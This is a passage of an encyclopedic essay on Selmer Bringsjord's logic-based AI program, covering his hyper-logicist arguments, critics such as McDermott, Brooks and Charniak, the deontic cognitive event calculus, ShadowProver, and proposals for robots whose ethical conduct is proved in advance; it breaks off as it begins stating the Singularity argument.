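# Selmer Bringsjord's logic-based program in artificial intelligence

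## What logic-based AI is, and Bringsjord's early case for it, 1991–2008

Selmer Bringsjord is a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Since 1991 he has argued that anyone who wants to build an artificial intelligence should write its knowledge in a formal logic and have the machine reason over that knowledge by proof. He also holds that human minds exceed any machine. Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) is the "Yes" half of a proposed debate book and gives Bringsjord the "No" side.

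Logicist, or logic-based, AI is as old as the field. At the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented Logic Theorist, a program that proved elementary theorems of logic, including contraposition (from "if p then q", infer "if not q then not p"). John McCarthy, who also attended and remained a logicist for life, wrote in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that logicist programs represent knowledge in the languages of mathematical logic and use logical inference to decide which actions will serve their goals.

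*The Role Of Logic In Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from the research institute SRI, distinguishes three uses of logic in AI: as a tool of analysis for the researcher, as a programming language, and as the machine's own way of representing knowledge and reasoning. Bringsjord's case concerns the third use, which is the most ambitious. In *New-Millennium Logic, Computing, & the Mind*, he and John Licato describe classical AI as the attempt to build "a machine able to itself use logic at the human level".

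### Formulas, proofs and the life of an agent

A formal logic is a language with an exact grammar, fixed rules of inference and a definition of what makes each formula true. Most logicist work starts from first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" over individual things. In this logic, "All copper conducts" becomes ∀x(Copper(x) → Conducts(x)), where ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then". From this formula and a second one, Copper(wire), a reasoner can derive Conducts(wire) in two steps, which together form a proof. The first step replaces x with a particular thing, here the wire. The second uses the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". Each step depends only on the shape of the formulas, so a machine can carry out or check the steps without understanding what copper is.

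The formulas a machine starts from make up its knowledge base. A program that searches for a proof of a given formula from such premises is called a theorem prover, or automated reasoner. Logicians write Φ ⊢ φ when the formula φ can be proved from the set of formulas Φ. No algorithm can tell, for every first-order formula and every set of premises, whether a proof exists, so a prover may run forever on a formula that has none. Engineers avoid this problem where they can, for example by limiting the machine to a fixed, finite set of objects. If the only objects are a, b and c, then "everything is F" means Fa and Fb and Fc, which is a formula of propositional logic. In propositional logic, an algorithm can always determine whether a proof exists, sometimes very quickly.

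Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, describe how reasoning of this kind could run a whole agent. A human designer studies the world and writes an initial set of formulas, Δ₀, all of them true in the designer's formal model of that world. These count as the agent's beliefs. An operation A then adjusts them, so that A[Δ₀] = Δ₁. The agent acts, its action may change the surroundings, and it senses again. What it senses arrives as further formulas, Γ₁, and the next adjustment takes in both sets:

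A[Δ₁ ∪ Γ₁] = Δ₂

The agent keeps sensing, adjusting and acting, and the sequence Δ₀, Δ₁, Δ₂, … is its life. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that A may use induction (generalising from cases) or abduction (inferring a likely explanation) as well as deduction. Many people assume that A can add only what follows by elementary deduction, which the two call a misunderstanding.

A stock example about a bird called Tweety shows why simple addition would fail. Suppose Δ₀ holds three formulas:

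- Bird(tweety)
- ∀x((Bird(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x)) → Flies(x)), or "birds that are not abnormal fly"
- ∀x(Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)), or "penguins do not fly"

Suppose too that A includes a default: treat a thing as normal unless the formulas prove otherwise. Nothing proves Tweety abnormal, so Δ₁ gains Flies(tweety), and the agent, whose goal is to keep the bird, shuts the window. Then its camera supplies Γ₁ = {Penguin(tweety)}. The third formula now yields ¬Flies(tweety), but Δ₁ still contains Flies(tweety), so the union of Δ₁ and Γ₁ is inconsistent with the formulas. A has to remove Flies(tweety) and the assumption of normality behind it, even though none of the three original formulas was false. Δ₂ then contains ¬Flies(tweety) and, by the contrapositive of the second formula, Abnormal(tweety).

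First-order logic cannot do this on its own because it is monotonic, meaning that if Φ ⊢ φ, then φ still follows when any premises are added to Φ. Much ordinary belief seems to need a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. Someone who learns from a screen that a tornado has flattened the neighbourhood stops believing that their house is standing, even though the premises that supported the belief are all still true.

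### Hyper-logicism

By 1991 logicists had a serious rival in connectionism, the view that intelligence is best explained and built through networks of simple units with adjustable weights. Connectionism had come back in the 1980s with a better method of training those networks. Paul Smolensky, Paul and Patricia Churchland, David Waltz and others held that "brain-like" architectures should replace or at least supplement logic-based ones. *In Defense of Hyper-Logicist AI* (Bringsjord and Zenzen 1991) opposed them and defended what it called the most extreme form of logicism, one that nobody had yet articulated.

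Ordinary logicism, as they define it, includes at least two claims. Persons are Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a digital computer), and a robotic person built by logicists would hold *some* of the propositions it thinks about as formulas in a symbol system. Logicists of this kind, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, still expected non-symbolic "transducers" to connect the symbols to the physical world, and connectionists were welcome to build those. Hyper-logicism leaves them no such job. It has three theses:

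1. Persons are Turing machines.
2. AI can produce a robotic person for whom *all* the propositions it deliberates about, hopes for or fears are formulas of a symbol system, which processes them by its own rules of reasoning.
3. AI can produce a robotic person none of whose mental processing involves subsymbolic encodings that the symbol system could not represent.

Bringsjord and Zenzen start by rejecting the best-known argument on their own side. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They took this to show that thought is symbolic, and that neural networks could at most explain how a brain implements the symbols. Bringsjord and Zenzen reply that recurrent networks were already modelling such abilities, and that this should surprise no one, because every neural network has a matching Turing machine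 and vice versa. They go further and claim that the network and the machine are mathematically the same object, and therefore share all their properties, including their "functional" ones.

That step looks too quick, because two machines that compute the same function can still differ in speed, in how they behave when damaged and in how easily they learn. Connectionists cared about those differences.

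Bringsjord and Zenzen do not prove the first thesis directly. They assume that persons are computational because both camps already do. A connectionist could object that a true analog network, built from the right physical material, would compute things no Turing machine can. Bringsjord and Zenzen answer that nobody has found such a device, and that its existence would contradict a version of the Church–Turing thesis, on which a suitably programmed Turing machine can do whatever any computing machine can. They answer the milder objection that networks might just be faster by extending "Turing machine" to cover quantum computers, without claiming that anyone could build one.

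Bringsjord and Zenzen argue for the second thesis by analogy with the history of geometry. Mathematicians were uneasy about Euclid's parallel postulate for about two thousand years before they developed consistent geometries without it, and Einstein then found that physical space follows one of those. Connectionists often cited psychological experiments in which people rarely reason by logic and do it badly when a task demands it. Bringsjord and Zenzen doubt the experiments but grant the result for the sake of argument. They say that human beings are a local sample of "mindspace", much as a flat tabletop is a local sample of a curved universe, and that elsewhere in mindspace there may be thinkers who easily handle 17 nested quantifiers.

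Bringsjord also argues that critics of logicism almost always attack first-order logic and treat its failings as those of logic in general. Second-order, nonmonotonic and intensional logics (the last deal with expressions such as "believes that") are also available. He considers the critics impatient, because logicians in AI "may need to toil for centuries".

The geometry supports a possibility, but it gives much weaker support to thesis 2, which concerns what AI can produce. A program with a timeline of centuries is also very hard to refute by pointing to its failures. The point about first-order logic has held up better, and Bringsjord has relied on it ever since.

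The third thesis rests on a thought experiment. In 2047 a newborn called Sue is "pared down" to her brain and placed in a vat, where electrodes supply all the input her eyes and ears would have. Her mental life is as vivid as anyone's, though she has no sensors and cannot act on the world. Bringsjord and Zenzen conclude that an agent without the subsymbolic processing that usually links agent and environment is possible, then physically possible, and then buildable. But Sue seems to be the wrong example, because she still relies on that processing. Her electrodes deliver the same kind of raw signal that sensory nerves carry, and her brain, a neural network, has to make sense of it. Bringsjord and Zenzen are more persuasive at the end, when they propose that an agent connected only to a keyboard could work on hard symbolic problems in economics.

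In the same year Bringsjord published a paper under his own name whose title asks whether the connectionist–logicist clash is "one of AI's wonderful red herrings". The equivalence argument suggests that it is. If networks and Turing machines can always stand in for each other, the question of which one a mind is has little content, and the remaining question is the practical one of which terms to use in designing a mind. In 1998 he and David Ferrucci, who later led IBM's Watson project, reviewed six books to find out whether logic and AI were divorced, separated or still married. They concluded that the two were happily married, and predicted that only logic-based AI, not connectionism, would bring real progress in understanding cognition.

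### McDermott, Brooks and Charniak

Two of the most damaging critics of logic-based AI had once been logicists. In 1985 Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott published a 710-page AI textbook that used first-order logic throughout, to represent everything from the shape of bowling balls in the chapter on vision to the meaning of English phrases in the chapter on parsing. Two years later McDermott recanted in "A Critique of Pure Reason".

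McDermott began by reconstructing the argument he had once accepted. It held that intelligent programs need a lot of knowledge, and that "this knowledge must be represented somehow in the program" (quoted in Hewitt 1986, *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*). Researchers should therefore write the knowledge down in logic first and worry later about the programs that will use it. This plan works only if a good part of thinking is deduction, and McDermott had come to believe that very few interesting inferences are deductive. For example, a person who finds an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is inferring a plausible cause, which can't be deduced from the cup. McDermott then considered six defences that a logicist might offer and rejected them all.

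McCarthy went through the same six defences in private notes, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), and conceded more than one might expect. He agreed that the soda-cup inference includes something besides deduction, though he thought deduction was an essential part of it. He dismissed the "metatheory" defence, in which a second theory governs the use of the first, because the first has to be sound anyway. He thought logic programming was only a good clue, because it could never supply all the logic that intelligent programs would need.

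Much then depended on nonmonotonic reasoning, and McDermott and Steve Hanks had devised a counterexample to the nonmonotonic logics of the day. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The reasoner assumes by default that facts persist unless something changes them, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. But the logics equally allowed a second story, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each story breaks the default exactly once, and the logics gave no basis for preferring the sensible one. McCarthy answered that within a few months his group alone had found two formalisms that solved the problem. He also bet that people who tried to invent a rival general formalism would "find themselves reintroducing most of logic".

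Hewitt thought McDermott had missed the main problem, which was inconsistency. Knowledge comes from many sources, and one small theory will imply that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is safe on a given day while another implies that it is not. Deduction works well within each theory but gives no way to choose between them. In classical logic, a single contradiction even proves every formula. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, wanted to keep logic for showing that a line of reasoning is sound, but to look elsewhere for a way to find it. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott's observations but would not give up the aim of writing knowledge down before programming.

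Bringsjord answers these objections by broadening the term "logicist AI". He and Govindarajulu write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it "isn't in the least restricted to any particular mode of reasoning". An abductive logic, for example, may handle the soda cup. This answer is fair but incomplete. Deduction has a settled account of what makes a conclusion correct, and in 1987 abduction had nothing comparable. Until somebody writes down the rules for the other modes, the claim that logic includes them is mostly a promise. The cognitive calculi that Bringsjord's laboratory later developed are partly an attempt to supply those rules.

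Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued against logic-based AI in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). He observed that evolution spent most of its time on perception and movement, and that reasoning and language came very late, which suggests that they are fairly simple once the rest is in place. His robots were built in layers that each linked sensing directly to action, with no central store of formulas. One layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. To locate a wall, such a robot used its sensors rather than a stored description. Applied to the agent cycle, Brooks's objection would be that the designer has done the difficult part before the cycle begins, by deciding that the scene divides into birds, penguins and windows and that these are the things that matter.

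Bringsjord and Govindarajulu address a version of this worry, that a hawk diving on its prey or an outfielder running down a fly ball does not appear to be proving theorems. They reply with two arguments that they call "brutally reductionistic". First, a proof system for first-order logic can simulate anything a Turing machine can compute. Second, since mathematics has its foundations in logic (the Mizar project alone had machine-checked around 50,000 theorems), any approach with a mathematical description also has a logical one. Neither is a strong reply to Brooks. Each kind of system can simulate the other, as Bringsjord had insisted in 1991, so simulation gives no reason to favour logic over networks or layered robots.

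Their engineering examples are better evidence. Eyal Amir and Pedrito Maynard-Reid used first-order theorem proving to steer a real robot around an office. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling used logic at the design stage to specify simple machines that reacted quickly at run time. The second example also supports much of Brooks's view, though, because the machine that runs contains no logic in the traditional sense. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call the fly-ball question open and put their hope in ever faster theorem provers.

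In July 2006, at the conference marking fifty years since Dartmouth, Charniak gave a talk entitled "Why Natural Language Processing is Now Statistical Natural Language Processing". He declared logicist AI moribund and the statistical approach the only promising one for the next 50 years. McCarthy and others defended logic, and most of the conference's energy came from this clash. This account comes from Charniak's opponents, in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Charniak had spent years writing programs that turned English into first-order formulas, but by 1993 he had given that up for statistics. Statistics is attractive here because an ordinary sentence has many grammatical readings, and frequencies taken from a large body of text can rank them, which a set of hand-written formulas does not do on its own.

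Bringsjord's response is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Artificial Intelligence*, and it concerns uncertainty, which some people take to be the reason the field left logic. He imagines himself as a robot that wants to fetch the mail. Let does(a, s) name the situation that results from taking action a in situation s. The robot asks its theorem prover to show that some series of actions exists which, starting from the study, ends in a situation where it has the mail:

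∃x₁, …, xₙ HaveMail(does(xₙ, does(xₙ₋₁, … does(x₁, s₁) … )))

If the prover succeeds, the actions named in the proof are the plan. One day Bringsjord walked towards his mailbox and found the way blocked by a crew cutting down one of his elms. This made the plan useless, as countless other accidents could have. He grants that "straight" logic of this sort will work "at best in only a few cases". But he says the example counts against only one planning method in one logic, and uncertainty has long been a standard topic for logicians and epistemologists.

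He is right that the example does not generalise to every logic. But Charniak's point was that statistical methods were getting better results in the study of language. A logic that copes with uncertainty may be possible, but that alone does not produce a better parser.

### The Logicist Manifesto

Two years after that conference, Bringsjord (2008) argued in *The logicist manifesto* that logic-based AI should become a self-contained field, "entirely divorced" from the other paradigms still grouped under AI, such as connectionism and the "continuous systems" approach. The article, in the *Journal of Applied Logic*, summarizes logic-based AI and rebuts objections he expected to this "declaration of independence". These objections concern the separation and are distinct from the charges that McDermott, Brooks and Charniak had made against logicist AI itself.

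In 1998 Bringsjord and Ferrucci had concluded that logic and AI were working well together. Ten years later, in a striking change, Bringsjord wanted logic-based AI to become a separate field. Charniak's verdict counts against logicists only if they are competing with statisticians at the same tasks. An independent field could instead set its own problems and judge its work by whether the proofs succeed.

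In the Tweety example, the agent cycle needs percepts that arrive as formulas, so something has to turn the camera's image into Penguin(tweety). Bringsjord and Govindarajulu acknowledge that the agent may include transducers for this purpose, and they report that neural networks were the best method known for a task as basic as reading handwritten digits. A logicist field cut off from connectionism would therefore have to get its agents' perception from outside the field, or else confine itself to reasoners that take typed input, like those of 1991. Bringsjord did not hold to this strict separation for engineering. In the encyclopedia entry, he and Govindarajulu advise builders to pick from a toolbox of logicist, probabilistic and neural techniques, and say that combining them makes "irresistibly good sense".

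## The logics and reasoning systems built on the program, 2005–2025

From the mid-2000s, Bringsjord and his colleagues at the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab began to write down the rules that he had so far only promised in his defence of logicism. They devised logics with operators for belief, intention and obligation, and built programs that search for proofs in them. They also argued that people could trust a robot whose every action was justified by such a proof.

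### Why first-order logic is too weak for minds

Suppose a detective knows that the owner of a certain knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective has no idea that he does. With K as a first-order predicate meaning "knows that", the situation looks like this:

- K(detective, Killer(owner(knife)))
- Moe = owner(knife)

First-order logic lets a reasoner swap two names for the same thing wherever they occur. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) give an example in which this rule leads from two premises to K(detective, Killer(Moe)), the false conclusion that the detective knows Moe is the killer. They use the example to argue that a logic of minds needs intensional operators, which don't allow such swaps. "Believes that" and "intends that" cause the same problem as "knows that".

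The example defeats the simplest first-order treatment, in which "knows" is a predicate like any other, but other treatments survive it. A common one adds possible worlds to the things the logic describes. "The owner of the knife" can then pick out Moe in the actual world and somebody else in a world that the detective has not ruled out, so the swap fails. Bringsjord rejects this remedy because of a 1985 proof of his that such structures are mathematically impossible, according to *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024). But possible worlds are standard in the logic of knowledge, and anyone willing to use them has less reason to abandon first-order logic.

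### The deontic cognitive event calculus

The group's own logics are called cognitive calculi. Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced the family in 2008, and most of the work described here uses one member, the deontic cognitive event calculus ("deontic" means concerning obligation). *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (Bringsjord and colleagues, 2018) gives a compact account of it.

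Every term in the calculus has a sort, or type. The main sorts are agents, moments, events, types of action (such as running), particular actions (such as Jack's running) and fluents, which are states of the world that can begin and end. The core of the calculus is an existing first-order theory called the event calculus. It has formulas such as happens(e, t), for "event e happens at moment t", and holds(f, t), for "fluent f holds at t", and axioms about which events start and stop which fluents.

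The intensional operators sit on top of this core:

- B(a, t, φ): agent a believes φ at time t. K, P, D and I work the same way for knowing, perceiving, desiring and intending.
- S(a, b, t, φ): a tells b that φ.
- C(t, φ): φ is common knowledge.
- O(a, t, φ, χ): if φ is the case, a ought to bring about χ.

Operators can nest. For example, B(john, now, P(mary, t, holds(raining, t))) means that John now believes that Mary perceived rain at t.

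The rules of inference follow the style of natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians reason on paper. The rule for belief is:

From B(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t₁ ≤ t₂, infer B(a, t₂, φ).

In words, if an agent believes the formulas in Γ, and φ can be proved from them, then the agent believes φ from then on. This holds of no human being. The group accepts it as an idealisation, and suggests that it suits organisations and strategic actors better than ordinary people. The rule for obligation is:

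From B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)).

In the calculus, an agent that believes it is in situation φ, and rightly believes that it ought to do χ in that situation, knows that it intends χ. People often fall short of this, and the group has used a dialect of the calculus to model weakness of will.

Under other rules, an agent that perceives φ also knows φ, and if an agent knows φ, then φ is true, so agents in this calculus can perceive only what is true.

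These rules also give the operators their whole meaning. Designers can add any operator they can write rules for, so the family is easy to extend. The drawback is that the family has no separate account of belief or duty to check the rules against, so a reader who doubts a rule has to argue about the rule itself.

### How ShadowProver searches for a proof

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, wanted to reuse the provers that already exist for first-order logic. Treating "believes" as a plain predicate would be the fastest way, but it produces contradictions like the one about Moe. Writing out all the rules of the calculus inside first-order logic is accurate but can be slow. Their prover, ShadowProver, alternates between two kinds of work:

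1. Replace every formula that starts with an intensional operator, in the premises and in the goal, with a symbol that has no inner structure. This symbol is the formula's "shadow", and identical formulas get the same one.
2. Give the result to an ordinary first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
3. Otherwise return to the original formulas and apply the rules for belief, obligation and so on wherever they fit. Also reason forward inside each agent's beliefs, by running the same procedure on what that agent believes.
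4. If this yields nothing new, report failure. If it does, add the new formulas to the premises and go back to step 1.

For example, the premises might be that John believes he is happy and that John believes he is smiling, and the goal that John believes he is both. Their shadows are three unrelated symbols, p, q and r, and no prover can derive r from p and q. ShadowProver therefore reasons inside John's beliefs, joins "happy" to "smiling", and adds the belief in both to the premises. This new premise has the shadow r, so the next call to the first-order prover succeeds. In the knife example, the detective's knowledge is replaced by a symbol that does not contain the name "owner(knife)", so the prover cannot use the equation to substitute "Moe" for that name.

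Govindarajulu and colleagues leave to future work the proofs that the method is sound (it never proves what does not follow) and complete (it finds a proof whenever one exists). The lack of a soundness proof is a limited problem, because a separate program can check each finished proof line by line. The lack of a completeness proof is more worrying when a verdict depends on *not* finding a proof, as one does in the group's best-known ethical example.

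### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is a long-studied ethical principle for cases in which every option does some harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned it into conditions that a program can test. Let Γ be the background formulas, and suppose that agent a considers an action at time t. The action is permissible, looking ahead as far as a chosen horizon, if it meets four conditions:

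- **F₁.** The action is not forbidden.
- **F₂.** Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a threshold γ.
- **F₃.** The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one. For a bad effect f and a later moment y, the second part reads Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)), meaning that no proof from Γ shows that the agent intends f.
- **F₄.** No bad effect is a means to a good one.

A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not face the choice at all, needs reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they set it aside.

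F₄ is the most original part. It tests whether a harm is a means to a good effect by deleting every background formula that mentions the things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means to it.

They tried the conditions on two trolley problems. A runaway trolley on track 1 is heading for two people, P₁ and P₂, who cannot get out of the way. In one scenario, the agent can switch it to track 2, where it will kill P₃. In the other, the agent can stop it only by pushing P₃ in front of it, which kills P₃. Each death counts as −1 and everything else as 0, so one death instead of two is a large enough gain to exceed the threshold γ, which is 0.5. The background also includes the agent's obligation to save P₁ and P₂, from which the obligation rule derives an intention to save them. The agent does not intend P₃'s death in either scenario.

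The switch and push cases differ only on F₄. If P₃ is removed from the switch case, the trolley still goes down track 2 and the pair still survive, but in the push case there is then nobody to push, and the trolley continues toward the pair.

| | Switching the trolley | Pushing P₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Background formulas | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
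| Testing F₄ | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | permissible | not permissible |

Testing F₁ and F₃ took another 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together. The scenarios come from a set of 19 that Marc Hauser and colleagues had tested on people, whose choices followed the doctrine.

The result shows that a program can compute a subtle moral distinction from explicit premises. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the deletion test "far from perfect". It becomes unintuitive when the harm and the good involve the same object, since deleting that object removes both. F₃ has a different weakness, because an agent passes its second part when no proof of a bad intention exists, and a search that runs out of time can look the same as one where there was no proof to find.

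The test also needs access to the agent's intentions. Suppose two self-driving cars must each hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog. If one has learned to like killing dogs, its action fails the doctrine, although the other car's identical action passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs. Asking the system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty.

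### False beliefs

The calculi were first applied to a test from child psychology. Anne puts a ball in box 1 while Sally watches. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the ball to box 2. Children are asked where Sally will look for the ball, and those younger than four or five usually answer "box 2", because that is where it is. In the calculus, the right answer, box 1, follows in a few steps. Sally perceived the ball in box 1, so she knew and believed that it was there. She perceived no event that would move it, and fluents persist unless an event ends them, so she believes that it is still there.

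Arkoudas and Bringsjord's 2008 paper simulated both the correct answer to the false-belief task and the young child's mistake. Bolander's *False-belief tasks and their formalisation* (2014) lists their system as an avatar in the virtual world Second Life. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks* (2019) extended the work to harder versions, in which Sally secretly watches Anne, Anne secretly watches Sally watching, and so on to any depth. They respond to the objection that people get lost by the third level by saying that many of their college students have little trouble proving the right answers. But proving an answer with training is a different skill from keeping track of such beliefs in daily life, so the deeper versions show more about what the logic can handle than about human minds.

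The shallow versions have a practical use. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) describes work with IBM on a meeting room that tracks what each participant believes. If someone has missed part of the discussion and acts on outdated information, the room is meant to correct them.

### Uncertainty and faulty perception

*Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) assigns each belief one of five levels: acceptable (1), some presumption in favour (2), beyond reasonable doubt (3), evident (4) and certain (5). The levels come from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who defined them by which of two attitudes is more reasonable but never defined "more reasonable". *Strength Factors* defines it by comparing probabilities where these exist. Where they don't, it compares how easily the background premises prove each claim or, for claims they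 don't prove, how much the premises would have to change. A conclusion gets the level of its weakest premise, and premises more than two levels apart cannot be combined.

They apply this to the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, yet one certainly will. On their account, the agent believes at level 5 that some ticket will win and at level 2 that none will. The three-level gap prevents the agent from combining the two beliefs in one inference.

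As published, this solution appears to fail. The same paper has a theorem that any belief held at one level is also held at every lower level. The agent therefore believes at level 2 that some ticket wins, and nothing prevents it from combining this belief with its level-2 belief that none does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the system a work in progress.

The 2024 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues widens the scale to eleven levels, from −5 (certainly not) to 5 (certain). Perception gave certainty in the 2017 system but now gives only level 4, because the senses can be wrong. Certainty is reserved for mathematics, and hearsay gives level 1. A belief persists only until the agent can prove otherwise, so new evidence can overturn it. A second program, ShadowAdjudicator, builds competing arguments and selects the stronger. The paper presents the new rules as additions to the old calculus,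 but they conflict with its treatment of perception, under which whatever an agent perceives is known and therefore true.

In one demonstration, a robot called PERI.2 worked on a puzzle in which visual clues determine where nine pieces go on a three-by-three board. One clue left four possible squares for the blue piece. Three were already taken, so the robot proved that the piece belonged in the fourth and put it there. The group then hid some of the clues with a fog machine. The robot could no longer find a proof, and it correctly left the puzzle unsolved.

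Another demonstration takes place in a simulated grid world, where two drones and a ground vehicle report on men working on a device that may be a bomb. The first drone sees only the building and a dust storm blinds the second, so the adjudicating program stays neutral. Radar then shows two men around the device, and the program's belief in a threat rises to level 1. When the dust clears, the second drone sees a car engine, and the program rates a threat "unlikely". These ratings depend on a rule written for the scenario, which gives the second drone's camera twice the weight of the radar.

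### The claim that a robot's conduct can be proved ethical

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose a way to be sure in advance that robots in hospitals or on battlefields will behave well. They argue that robots should perform only actions that "can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". People choose an ethical code and translate it into formulas. They then add general truths about time and action, and facts about the robot's workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. Before acting, the robot must prove from all of this that the action is permissible. It must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, except where duties conflict.

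Their main argument is that proof gives better grounds for trusting a robot than testing does. A robot that has passed every test may still fail the next case, whereas a proof guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. They allow that a different approach might also work, though they don't see one. Bringsjord has made the point more boldly in talks. In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), he warned that immoral robots would leave us "killed, or worse", and his 2019 lecture with Michael Giancola was titled *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*.

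One difficulty is that people have to write the code and the axioms. Two short trolley stories took nearly 40 formulas each, including the duty to save P₁ and P₂, which the agent would ideally have worked out for itself. A hospital would need a formula for the status of every relevant procedure in every relevant context. Bringsjord and colleagues regard the human role as a merit because they think overseers should choose the code. Overseers can also mix theories, for example by using utilitarian rules for painkillers and strict prohibitions for mercy killing. This is a good answer to who should decide, but it does little to reduce the labour or the risk of mistakes. In 2006 they also thought that machines would be unable to work directly with natural language for the foreseeable future, but large language models have proved them wrong. Software might now draft the formulas, though somebody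 would still have to check that they match the meaning of the code.

The 2006 paper said that proofs would come with explanations in ordinary English, but these have also been slow to arrive. In 2022 the RAIR Lab's publication list included Giancola and Bringsjord's "Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal Logic Proofs" (RAIR Lab, 2022).

Proof search is also computationally demanding. It is undecidable even for first-order logic, and the cognitive calculi are richer. One response is to translate the problem into a simpler logic with faster provers. ShadowProver does part of this when it hides the intensional formulas. The *Strength Factors* system goes further by turning "a believes that b believes Q" into a first-order formula in which Q carries a label for whose belief it is. Such a translation has to preserve the original meaning, and the case of Moe shows what happens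 when it does not. Bringsjord and colleagues offer two more responses in the 2024 paper. One is to move to a higher-order logic, which can shorten some proofs enormously, as Kurt Gödel showed, although a short proof may still be hard to find. The group also sets a time limit.

Each run in the 2024 demonstrations took at most three seconds on a laptop, but the demonstrations involved only a nine-piece puzzle, a game-show problem and a small grid world. They don't show how search time would grow with the number of formulas a real hospital would need. The effect of a time limit also depends on the rule the robot follows. A robot that acts only when it can prove an action is permitted will do nothing if time runs out, which is safe in the fog but could be fatal to a patient who needs a drug.

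The hardest objection is that the formulas may not match the world. The 2006 argument against testing applies here too, because the robot's premises about wards, patients and drugs come from observation, which is just as fallible as a record of successful trials. The calculus also idealises agents. Bringsjord and colleagues concede in the 2018 paper that one of its rules ignores agents that fail to carry out their intentions, such as a robot with a slipping gripper. The graded beliefs of 2024 are a partial reply, since a robot that rates its own perceptions can hold back when they are poor, but they cannot help with a hazard that nobody thought to describe. A proof does list everything it assumed, so investigators can look for the false premise after an accident.

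## The encyclopedia entry and the argument that machine learning is not learning, 2017–2020

While their laboratory was building these systems, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also wrote a long entry on artificial intelligence for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard reference work for philosophers. The entry, published in mid-2018, grew out of a draft that Bringsjord had written alone, and its notes still contain a stray "I", probably left over from that draft. A few months before it appeared, at a conference in Leeds, they and two colleagues had argued that the learning machines then coming to dominate the field do not learn anything.

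### A survey that defends a "theory of everything"

Most of the entry is a survey. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu follow the standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and explain neural networks and probabilistic methods with little polemic. They argue for their own views when they discuss topics the textbook leaves out, such as creativity and learning by reading, and when they defend what they call the "logicist theory of everything" about cognition.

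The theory rests on the two reductionistic arguments they gave in reply to the worry about the diving hawk. The first holds that first-order proof can simulate any Turing machine, which it does by describing the machine in formulas. Some formulas state what is on the tape at the start, and each instruction becomes a formula of its own. "In state 3, on reading a 1, move right and go into state 5" becomes:

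∀t∀x((State₃(t) ∧ Head(x, t) ∧ One(x, t)) → (State₅(t+1) ∧ Head(x+1, t+1)))

With a few more formulas to specify that the rest of the tape stays unchanged, "the machine halts" is provable if and only if the machine halts. So if a hawk's brain computes its dive, and a Turing machine could do the same computation, then some first-order proof matches that computation step by step.

But these formulas describe tape squares and machine states, not the prey. A theorem prover that simulates a neural network this way is just a slow computer. It is not reasoning about the world, which logicist AI was meant to do. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) makes a similar point about provers that run a whole cognitive calculus inside first-order logic: such a prover "simply functions as a programming system".

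The second argument, from the logical foundations of mathematics, conflates describing a system in logic with building it out of logic. Astronomers could rewrite the equations for a planet's orbit in set theory, but that would not mean the planet moves by carrying out proofs.

Both arguments show that any mind that computes could be implemented in logic. Whether logic is the right choice for building one depends on speed, cost and reliability. According to the notes, the best theorem provers still failed on problems in elementary set theory that good undergraduates solve routinely.

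### The Singularity, and Searle's reassurance

Computability comes up again in the closing section, on the Singularity. This is the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and go on making themselves smarter. The argument under discussion is I. J. Good's from 1965, as David Chalmers restated it in 2010:

1. People will create AI as intelligent as they are.
2. That AI will create a more intelligent one, AI⁺.
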